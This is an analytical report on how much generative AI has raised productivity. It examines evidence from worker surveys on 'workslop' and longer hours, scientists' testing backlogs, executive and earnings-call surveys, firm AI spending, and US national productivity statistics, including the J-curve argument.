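In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, coined the word "workslop" for polished AI output with too little substance to be useful. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of the 1,150 full-time American desk workers in their online survey had received workslop in the past month. Each case took two hours to resolve on average.

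BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% of employees who received workslop (186 × 12 × 4,000 is about $8.9 million). The average across all staff is about $74 a month. At $40 per hour of work, that is 1.9 hours, or about 1.1% of working time. Late in 2025, American workers said generative AI was saving 2.0% of all work hours, so workslop on this scale would cancel about half of the saving. The share cancelled is probably smaller, because desk workers are likely to save more time than the average worker.

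A bigger problem with the estimate is that people also wrote bad memos before ChatGPT. If a careless colleague would have sent an equally poor one without AI, then AI did not add those two hours. Recipients may not know whether AI wrote a document, and they may remember the worst cases best. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since it advertises its coaching platform as a remedy on the same page.

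The randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no sign that users' close colleagues lost time, although its logs could have missed some lost time. The trial also tested an earlier tool. The BetterUp survey is reasonable evidence that workslop is common, but it doesn't show how much time AI has added to recipients' work.

Sending workslop may also harm the sender's reputation. Recipients considered colleagues who sent it less creative, capable and reliable than before, according to 404 Media's *AI ‘Workslop’ Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*. That gives people a reason to check their work before sending it, if they find out what their colleagues think.

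### Busier days at a technology company

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, ITPro reported.

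Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that people had taken on work that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, such as reviewing code while an AI agent ran in the background.

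People said they felt momentum while using AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which extra effort becomes the norm, which pushes people to do still more. The software developer Willison (2026) had noticed the same effect in his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

Longer working days can make a productivity gain look larger than it is. Suppose a designer is paid for 40 hours a week but starts working 44, and produces 10% more. Her output per paid hour has risen by 10%, but her output per hour worked has not changed. Payroll records would probably miss the four extra hours, so the Danish study's finding that hours stayed flat does not rule out extra unpaid work.

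The Berkeley study explains how AI can lengthen the working day, but not how often it does. It covered one company in an industry full of keen AI users, and it had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have become busier anyway. They described the research as still in progress when they published these findings in February 2026. In the Copilot trial, by contrast, people offered the tool worked about 15 minutes less outside regular hours each week. The early version of Copilot could not run long jobs in the background, which may partly explain why the two studies differ.

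### Longer hours in jobs exposed to AI

Larger studies of working hours mostly compare occupations by their "AI exposure", meaning how closely their tasks match what AI can do. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used diaries in which about 124,000 Americans each recorded everything they did on one day between 2004 and 2023. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up.

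The difference of 3.75 hours a week between the two occupations is too large for chatbots alone to explain. Even in November 2024, almost a year after the diaries end, only 26% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. If the share of users were 40 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, each extra user would have had to work about nine hours longer a week to produce the difference (3.75 ÷ 0.4).

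Over the full two decades, the same gap in exposure to AI of all kinds was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week. The difference was about half as large when the researchers compared each occupation only with itself over time. This may be partly because AI helps employers monitor their staff. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring. The link between exposure and hours was also stronger where workers had less bargaining power. These findings concern AI in general, and most of the data come from before chat assistants existed.

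In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) used a different exposure ranking and data that run into 2026, and reached a different result. Workers in exposed jobs worked longer hours before language models arrived, but the link between exposure and hours weakened markedly afterwards. Ahn and Carollo see this as a sign of weaker demand for those workers. They also found that people in exposed jobs had become more likely to change activities without changing jobs, which fits the wider roles that Ranganathan and Ye observed.

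ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer activity, compared AI users with non-users among 9,140 office workers at 467 firms from April to September 2026, according to Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). PCWPlus' *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ* ("Study finds regular AI users spend more time working") reports that the average workday lasted 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 hours for non-users. The gap was therefore about 50 to 90 minutes, and ActivTrak's headline used the upper figure.

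This is only a correlation. People with too much to do have more reason to try AI, and people with demanding jobs tend to work long days and have plenty of writing or coding to hand over. Part-time staff work shorter days, so they have less time to use AI.

ActivTrak also measured the span of the workday, which includes breaks. Someone who goes to the gym at noon and answers email at seven can have a longer span than a colleague who works straight through until five, while working fewer hours. In Zoom's survey, some AI users reported exercising or running errands at midday, according to Royle. Following the same people from before they started using AI would be more informative, especially if they were compared with similar people who had not started.

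### More ideas than scientists can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, about three times what the average American user reports. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, so the sample may contain too many heavy AI users. Google, which makes the Gemini models, led the study with its AI laboratory DeepMind and researchers at MIT.

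A backlog grows when one stage of work speeds up and the next does not keep up. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) ("MIT and Google publish major report") gives the example of a laboratory that comes up with ten promising ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the laboratory can test only ten, it completes 25% more tests and adds 90 ideas to the queue.

Much of the benefit then depends on whether people can move to the slow stage. In a hypothetical insurance office, ten clerks draft decisions on 400 claims a day and a manager can approve up to 420. With AI, the clerks draft 600, but the office settles only 420, a gain of 5%. If one clerk moves to approving claims and works as fast as the manager, the other nine draft 540 and the office can settle them all, a gain of 35%. Moving staff may not help a laboratory if the limit is an expensive instrument or the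 months a cell culture takes to grow.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common bottleneck, named by 24% of all the scientists and 30% of those in physical sciences and engineering.

A longer queue of ideas may lead to more discoveries, because a laboratory can test the best ten of 100 ideas instead of the only ten it has. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said the study had not examined the quality of the hypotheses, but he suspected many were worth considering. More than 80% of the scientists said their own or their laboratory's output had risen over three years, but nearly half said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects.

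Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Checking therefore took at least about 16% of the saved time on average (0.43 × 10% + 0.46 × 25%). That is a little over an hour of the seven hours saved, assuming the scientists had not already subtracted it. On these figures, checking reduces the saving but would not cancel it for most of them.

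### Pressure to use AI

Employers can demand more work once they know their staff have AI. In the Northeastern survey, Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employers had expected more work since AI became available. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people used it. Widespread use may have led employers to raise their targets, but demanding employers may also push their staff hardest to use AI.

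An October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans with computer-based jobs, commissioned by the time-tracking software company Hubstaff, had a similar result. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 46% of AI users said their employer had expected them to handle more since they started using it. Only 26% said they had put saved time into extra tasks.

Higher expectations can turn saved time into output, but they cause problems when employers expect more than AI can deliver. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees feel pressure to use AI even when it slows them down, and that some exaggerate how much it helps. Suppose AI lets a team do 5% more work, but its members tell their manager it's 20%. If the manager raises their target by 20%, they have to make up the difference by working longer or doing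 worse work, which may create more workslop for others.

Some employers also track how much their staff use AI. ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026) appears on a website that sells tools for measuring AI use and comparing it against benchmarks. Prompts are easy to count, but an employee who has to use AI every day can easily raise the count by asking it to rewrite an email that was already fine.

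A mandate can therefore raise adoption without raising the benefit. The table illustrates this by comparing free choice with a rule that everyone must use the chatbot. It uses the earlier invented example, in which workers' benefits ranged evenly from one to five hours a month and using the chatbot took three hours of effort.

| Monthly average per worker, including non-users | Free choice | Mandate |
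|---|---|---|
| Share who use the chatbot | 50% | 100% |
| Benefit | 2 hours | 3 hours |
| Effort | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Net benefit | 0.5 hours | 0 |

Adoption doubles and the total benefit rises by half, but the net benefit disappears because the new users all put in more effort than they get back. An employer who looked only at adoption, or asked only about time saved, would think the policy had worked.

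A mandate could still help if workers underestimate the tool, or if the benefit depends on everyone using it, as it might with shorter meetings. A mandate also differs from the encouragement in the Danish study, which often came with tools and training and which workers could refuse.

Scientists face less direct pressure. Aiken et al. (2026) argue that research careers reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive even if it doesn't improve the quality of the work. They cite a survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Only 27% felt they had adequate training, and 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

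### Will checking take less time with practice?

Some of this extra work may disappear as people learn to use AI. Fortune (2025) contrasts the workslop explanation for disappointing results with another report's claim of a "learning gap", meaning that people and organisations do not yet know how to use AI well. A lawyer new to AI might spend 12 minutes checking each of ten summaries, or two hours in all. If she learns that six of them are of a kind AI handles reliably and need only two minutes each, her checking time falls to one hour.

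That kind of learning is difficult when AI fails at tasks that look as easy as the ones it can do, as the consultants using GPT-4 found. A new model may also make different mistakes. The evidence on whether users improve with practice is mixed. Customer support agents who closely followed their tool's suggestions improved over several months, but METR's developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with a new code editor.

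Users seem to adjust their checking to the task. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The messages do not show what they checked elsewhere, such as in published papers or in the laboratory.

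Codreanu does not expect checking to disappear as models improve, because replication, clinical testing and expert judgement are part of how science works. Even in an ordinary office, halving the time it takes to check each document saves no checking time if people produce twice as many.

Workslop may be harder to reduce through practice, because the person who saves time by sending it isn't the one who has to fix it. Senders who never hear about the repairs have no reason to improve. Managers could make them aware of the problems by returning poor work to whoever submitted it. Repeating the BetterUp survey would show whether workslop is becoming less common, and the results would be more useful if the survey also measured how much time people lose to poor work written without AI.

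## Surveys of executives: what firms say they have gained

A worker's estimate of the time she saves leaves out the time her colleagues lose to checking and fixing work, but that lost time affects how much her firm sells with the staff it has. Economists have therefore asked senior executives how AI has affected their firms as a whole. Most executives say it has not yet changed productivity.

### Nine in ten report no effect

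In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of firms used AI, but 89% said it had made no difference to their productivity over the past three years. In every country except Australia, the researchers gave larger firms more weight, so these figures are closer to shares of employees than shares of firms.

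The survey covered many kinds of AI, including robots and driverless vehicles. The closest category to chat assistants was text generation with language models, which only 41% of firms used.

To measure productivity, the researchers asked executives how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee". Executives could answer that it had no impact, or choose an increase or decrease of either less than 5% or more than 5%. To calculate an average, the researchers counted each small change as 2.5% and each large one as 7.5%. The average was a gain of 0.29% over the three years. Since only 11% of firms reported any effect, the average among those firms was about 2.6% (0.29 ÷ 0.11).

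American executives reported an average gain in sales per employee of no more than 0.29%. In the same season, American workers said generative AI was saving 2.0% of all work hours. If both groups are right, at most about a seventh of the saved time led to higher sales per employee.

### When "no impact" means "too small to notice"

Suppose a wholesaler has 100 employees and sells $40 million of goods a year. If AI raises its sales by 0.5%, the gain is $200,000, which could easily be less than one customer's order. To find that gain, the finance director would have to separate it from the effects of price rises, new customers and changes in staff. She doesn't know what the firm would have sold without AI, so she could reasonably answer "no impact" in a survey.

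If the 89% of firms that reported no impact had really gained 0.5% each, the average gain would be about 0.74% instead of 0.29%. The bands can also overstate gains, because a firm that gained 1% and said so would count as having gained 2.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that although nobody can know how AI will affect every part of the economy, senior executives are likely to have informed views about their own firms. They show that executives' forecasts of sales and employment have predicted actual sales and employment a year later. Firms that forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than others grew about 5 points faster, so the forecasts were informative but exaggerated the differences between firms.

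Executives can check last year's sales forecast against this year's accounts, but the accounts don't show how much of the sales growth came from AI. Many executives also have little experience with the tools. In a typical week, 28% of those surveyed did not use AI and another 41% used it for an hour or less.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. They could say this without believing that AI had helped their firm. A manager who writes reports faster, for example, might see no change in sales per employee.

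The executives' answers are therefore good evidence that most firms had not become 10% more productive by early 2026, but much weaker evidence against a gain of 1%.

### What changed by summer 2026

The researchers repeated the survey in summer 2026 with nearly 9,000 executives, adding Canada, Mexico and South Africa. The new results are productivity gains per year, while the earlier ones were three-year totals, which the table converts to annual figures.

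| | Winter 2025–26, four countries | Summer 2026, seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Executives' own use of AI per week | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Productivity gain per year, past three years | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Expected gain per year, next three years | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Adding three countries could explain part of the increase in these averages, but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the original four countries again supplied about 6,000 of the responses and their adoption rate was still 69%, adoption in the three new countries would have to be 96% to bring the overall figure to 78%.

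By the same reasoning, the new countries would need an average productivity gain of about 1.2% over three years, or 0.8% if the published 0.2% a year is rounded up from 0.15%. The highest figure for any country in the winter survey was Australia's 0.49%.

Comparisons within one country are safer. The British survey asked the same questions in early 2025 and again that winter. Over that period, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The American adoption rate in the winter survey was 78%, the same as the seven-country rate, but the two figures cover different populations, so the match doesn't show that adoption had stalled.

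The total gain that executives reported rose from 0.3% in the winter survey to 0.6% in the summer survey. It is more likely that some executives had changed their minds about the whole period, or that the new countries accounted for part of the difference, than that gains suddenly accelerated. Both surveys asked about the past three years, so the periods overlap by about two and a half years. If both figures were right, firms gained about as much in the latest six months as in the previous three years.

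The forecasts may also be unreliable. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. The share reporting an actual reduction in 2026 was about half that. American employees in the winter survey expected productivity to rise by 0.9% over three years, compared with the 2.3% that American executives expected.

### Why finance executives see more than their revenue shows

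Some executives report much larger gains when asked about output instead of sales. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives in late 2025. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment.

The separate answers about revenue and employment allow a second estimate of productivity. If an executive says AI raised revenue by 2% and reduced employment by 1%, the implied gain in revenue per worker is about 3%. The direct estimates below come from the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*.

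| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output per worker, asked directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Gain implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects quality improvements and delays. Staff may work faster now while the firm is still learning how to sell more, and better service may take time to attract customers. In all four sectors they studied, the direct estimate for 2025 was close to the implied gain expected in 2026, consistent with a delay of about a year.

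But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. Those who believe AI has already made their staff more productive will naturally expect revenue to follow. Asking them in early 2027 what happened to revenue in 2026 would be a better test.

The gap could also have less hopeful causes. Workers may have used some of the saved time to rest, as the Korean survey suggested. An executive may judge the gain by the marketing team, which uses AI every day, and overlook the warehouse. Competition may also force firms to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices, so that output per worker rises but revenue does not.

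Even the lower estimate for 2025 is at least twice the three-year gain that American executives in the international survey reported. The way the researchers converted answers into numbers may partly explain the difference. In the finance survey, the smallest gain an executive could choose was "1 to 5%", which counted as 3%, and a gain of more than 10% counted as 15%. The international survey used 2.5% and 7.5%. The finance survey also drew some respondents from a professional association and a university's alumni, who may be keener on AI than other executives.

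Firms that said they invested in AI mainly to improve their products or reach customers had implied gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than similar firms that gave neither reason. Investing to cut labour costs had no clear link with productivity. The larger gains are encouraging if AI is helping firms make better products, but some may come at other firms' expense. If a furniture shop uses AI to win customers from the shop next door, its revenue per worker rises while its neighbour's falls.

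Revenue per worker also leaves out the cost of the AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues found in *AI, productivity, and work* that most AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, according to a summary of the research. A firm that earns 0.6% more per worker but spends all of the increase on subscriptions has no net gain.

### What executives tell investors

Listed companies discuss their results with investors on quarterly earnings calls. In *AI and Productivity: What Firms Are Saying on Earnings Calls*, Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan (2026) of the St. Louis Fed analysed about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 American firms between 2000 and 2025. They searched for words such as "efficiency" and used a language model, Qwen3-3B, to classify the sentences that contained them. By the end of 2025, about 15% of sentences about productivity also mentioned AI.

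About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. The AI sentences were also more likely to describe productivity as rising (95%, compared with 75% of the others).

Executives' positive tone on these calls is weak evidence, because they want investors to think well of the company. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity.

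The focus on the future is more informative, since executives who could point to gains already made would have good reason to mention them. The exact share is uncertain because the model may have misclassified some results as plans. It also classified most productivity sentences that didn't mention AI as forward-looking, which seems high for calls held to discuss the past quarter. If it often made this error, the true share is below 95%. The difference between AI and other sentences would still be meaningful unless the error was more common in sentences that mentioned AI.

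### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not

Researchers who use company accounts don't have to rely on executives' opinions about what AI achieved. The most positive result from such data is European. According to a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption raised firms' productivity by 4% without job losses in the short term.

That is hard to reconcile with what executives report. In the winter survey, 65% of German firms used AI. If each had gained 4%, the average gain across all German firms would be 2.6%, about ten times what German executives reported. The executives may have missed most of the gain, or the 4% estimate from the comparison between firms may include advantages that the adopters already had.

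British data show how large those advantages can be. Yotzov and colleagues matched survey answers to company accounts and found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Their estimates imply that firms using AI produced roughly 20% more value per employee than other firms. If British executives are right that AI raised productivity by less than 0.3%, it can explain very little of that gap. Even if AI had no effect, a study that adjusted away four-fifths of a gap this size would still show a gain of about 4%.

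British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. AI may have helped them, or successful firms may have had more money and time to try it. Comparing changes in productivity over time would therefore not show whether AI caused the gains.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, that American firms using AI more broadly also performed better. But a well-managed firm is likely both to perform better and to find more uses for AI, so the link does not show that AI improved performance. About 66% of firms used AI to help people with tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

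In South Korea, by contrast, Nam found no significant effect on productivity up to five years after adoption. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as AI. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that some datasets track firms inventing AI while others track firms using it, and that the choice of data can change the conclusion. A retailer that hires engineers to build a pricing system and an accountancy firm that buys ChatGPT licences may both count as adopters, but only the accountancy firm provides evidence about chat assistants.

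### A few firms do most of the spending

Most firms spend so little on AI that a large effect would be surprising. In March 2026, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked American executives about all AI costs, including software, hardware, training and technical support (*How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, 2026). Planned spending for 2026 averaged $2,068 per employee, up from $1,358 in 2025. But more than half of firms planned to spend $200 or less per employee, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800. In the summer survey of seven countries, 2% of firms accounted for over half of all AI spending.

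Payment records show the same imbalance. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, analysed spending by more than 70,000 businesses in July 2026. The median firm that paid for AI spent $12 per employee that month, according to TechInformed, enough to buy a $30 licence for two in every five employees. Among the top 1%, the median was about $7,400, and PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) puts the top tenth at roughly $650. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but the overall median of $12 a month, or $144 a year, fits the executives' answers.

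If the gains are as concentrated as the spending, the average can rise while most firms see no change. In this invented example, 100 firms of equal size take part in two surveys, and only the two heaviest spenders improve between the first survey and the second. The international survey counts every gain above 5% as 7.5%, so it would record the figures in the last column both times.

| | Number of firms | True gain, first survey | True gain, second survey | Gain recorded in both surveys |
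|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spenders | 2 | 15% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Moderate spenders | 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| All other firms | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 100 | 0.55% | 0.85% | 0.40% |

The true average rises by more than half, although nothing has changed for 98 of the firms. The recorded average stays the same, so a survey with these bands is poor at detecting very large gains at a few firms. Adding higher bands, such as 10% to 20% and above 20%, would help.

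There is less evidence that the heaviest spenders gain the most. In the finance executives' survey, firms that invested in AI had larger implied gains than firms that didn't, but higher spending was only modestly associated with larger gains. Some heavy spending is also not mainly meant to make staff faster. For example, a software company may pay for large amounts of computing to run AI features that it sells to customers.

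The typical firm's small budget may still be worthwhile, since a gain too small for its executives to notice could cover the cost.

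## National statistics and the argument that gains come late

Statisticians compile national statistics from records of what businesses produce and how many hours people work, so the results don't rely on executives' guesses about what their firms would have sold without AI. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the previous two decades, but the statistics don't show how much of the faster growth is due to AI.

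### Labour productivity has sped up more than TFP

In July 2026, Ozkan and colleagues contrasted executives' optimism on earnings calls with national total factor productivity, which had grown by only 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. The San Francisco Fed, which calculates that figure, added another quarter to its *Total Factor Productivity* page in August. The page shows a fall of 0.42% over the four quarters to mid-2026.

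Both figures adjust for how intensively firms use their staff and equipment. A bakery that runs its ovens for 16 hours a day instead of eight can bake more bread without better methods or more ovens. This adjustment is an estimate; without it, TFP rose by 1.1%.

Labour productivity looks healthier. It grew by 2.1% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the same as its average annual growth since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annualised rate of 3.6% for the latest quarter alone.

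Growth figures are steadier over longer periods. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares recent growth with the computer boom and the slow years that followed.

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year | TFP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Labour productivity growth has risen by one percentage point, but total factor productivity growth has risen by only 0.2 points. Investment in equipment and more intensive use of staff and machines contributed 1.3 points a year to recent labour productivity growth, nearly double their earlier contribution.

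Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better measure than output per hour for detecting an effect of chat assistants. If a clerk settles more claims with the same computer and a cheap subscription, nearly all of the gain should appear in TFP. A new data centre can raise national output per hour by adding capital, even if no office worker gets faster.

Economists also estimate the probability that the United States has entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth, using models that assume productivity alternates between long stretches of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the probability at 57% using labour productivity and 21% using total factor productivity (TFP). *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy?* (2026), a speech by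 St. Louis Fed president Musalem, gives his staff's estimate for early 2026 as 25%. These estimates cover fast growth from any cause, including causes unrelated to AI.

### A few industries account for the pickup

If chatbots caused the faster growth, it should be strongest in the industries that use them most. The Kansas City Fed found that productivity growth roughly doubled, from 1.2% a year in the 2010s to 2.5% a year between mid-2022 and mid-2025, but came from fewer industries. The industries that contributed least, which together make up 64% of the economy, added nothing overall because gains in some offset losses in others.

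The largest contributors were retail, information, professional services and real estate. Some of these use a lot of AI, but they had also led growth in the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution increased more than the information industry's, although manufacturers use less AI.

Industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth. An extra 10 percentage points of adoption was associated with about two percentage points more growth a year. That is too much for AI alone to explain, because if all firms were the same size, adopters' productivity would have to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms'. The researchers warn that fast growth may lead firms to adopt AI, and that other factors could affect both.

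Differences in AI adoption between industries explained only about 3% of the variation in how much their contributions to national growth changed. Li similarly finds that professional services contributed more than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not speed up.

Some economists see a larger effect. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who argued that AI was making a "large contribution", citing rising output and falling employment in information and communication technology. He attributed earlier job cuts to overhiring in the pandemic, but noted that they had continued during the industry's boom. However, that boom may come partly from selling AI. A company that rents out computing power can double its sales with few extra staff, whether or not its customers benefit.

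### How reported hours became a 1.1% gain

Bick, Blandin and Deming instead started from workers' answers to their national survey and estimated what those answers would mean for the economy. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives their estimate for November 2024.

Users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their work hours, or 1.4% of all work hours when non-users count as saving nothing. The researchers put the data on hours, wages and time savings into a standard model of the whole economy and estimated a productivity gain of 1.1%.

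The gain in output can be smaller than the saving in time because output also depends on capital, such as buildings and machines. For example, if labour accounts for 60% of the value of production, getting 1.4% more work from the same staff with the same capital raises output by about 0.8% (1.4 × 0.6). Weighting hours by wages raises the result if better-paid workers save more time.

The researchers also calculated that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, and noted that this resembles the results of several experiments. But they could only narrow AI use to between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours. A 1.1% gain could therefore mean 20% to 85% more output in each hour of AI use, so the match with the experiments is weak support.

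The full 1.1% would appear in the statistics only if workers judged their time savings correctly, their colleagues lost no time as a result, and all the saved time became extra output or fewer paid hours. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* also cautions that some data are based on the assumption that people use all saved time productively. If only a third of the saved time became output, the highest share suggested by the Korean survey, the gain would be about 0.4%. The statistics must also cover the work. The main American series leaves out government, so a council office that answers letters faster does not affect it.

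The national figures are consistent with the full 1.1% gain. Fortune (2026) compares it with productivity growth of 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, or about 3.9% over the two years. Subtracting 1.1% from that total leaves 1.4% a year, close to the rate before ChatGPT. But the figures would be the same if something else had caused that 1.1%.

By the second quarter of 2026, reported time savings had grown to 2.2% of work hours. If the productivity gain grew in proportion, it reached about 1.7%, or roughly half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. That yearly gain could account for about half of the recent acceleration in labour productivity, but it is more than twice the acceleration in total factor productivity (TFP).

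The researchers later checked whether productivity had grown faster in industries that reported larger time savings. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above the industry's pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time saved account for only about a tenth of the variation in this growth between industries.

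Saving 1% of working time should raise output per hour by about 1%, not 2.7%. Either the survey misses much of what AI contributes, or productivity grew faster in industries that use more AI partly for other reasons. For example, if a software firm dismissed surplus staff in 2023, its output per worker would jump even if the remaining staff never used a chatbot.

### Why half a point a year is hard to see

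Williams (2026) reports in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* that annual productivity growth has ranged from −2% to 7%. Recessions, changes in the mix of jobs and measurement errors all affect the measured rate. If annual growth typically differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, and each year's deviation is independent of the others, a ten-year average would still have a standard error of about half a point (1.5 ÷ √10), which is as large as the effect researchers are looking for.

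Statisticians also revise the figures. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported that the bureau later lowered this to 1.8%, and by late May Musalem was quoting 1.6%.

Other revisions affect several years at once. In the same March release, the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 onwards. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised estimated productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Over six years, the difference adds roughly 1.2% to the level of productivity, about as much as Bick, Blandin and Deming's entire estimate for AI.

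The lower count of hours may be wrong. Employers often include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they give the bureau, but leave them out of the unemployment insurance reports that the bureau uses to correct those headcounts. According to the Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*, this could bias the estimates. If statisticians count the output of a building crew but miss two of its ten workers, the crew looks 25% more productive than it is.

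A real boom can therefore go unnoticed for years. According to *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), the figures available in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in American productivity, and only later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. When the San Francisco Fed's researchers ran their model on revised data up to 1997, the results still did not clearly show whether a boom had begun. As in recent years, labour productivity gave a stronger signal than TFP.

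That resemblance is a reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't make a boom likely. Temporary surges also look promising at first.

### Solow's paradox and the productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, although companies had been buying computers for decades. Musalem and others now apply Solow's paradox to AI.

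In 2021, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson proposed an explanation called the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to retrain staff, redesign jobs and write new procedures. This takes working hours that could have gone into products for customers. National accounts count a new machine as output, but they mostly do not count trained staff and better procedures, which are also valuable assets. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build these assets.

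Later, the assets help firms produce more. Statisticians never recorded these assets as capital, so they attribute the extra output to higher TFP and overstate TFP growth. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

In this invented example, a firm's 100 workers each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop serving customers to reorganise the firm's work around AI. All 100 then return to ordinary work and produce 103 units a year. Two of the three extra units come from the new procedures and training, and one comes from an improvement in efficiency that needed no investment.

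| | Before | Each year of reorganising | Each year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 95 | 103 |
| Value of uncounted assets built that year | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| Measured TFP, compared with before | – | −5% | +3% |
| True TFP, compared with before | – | 0% | +1% |

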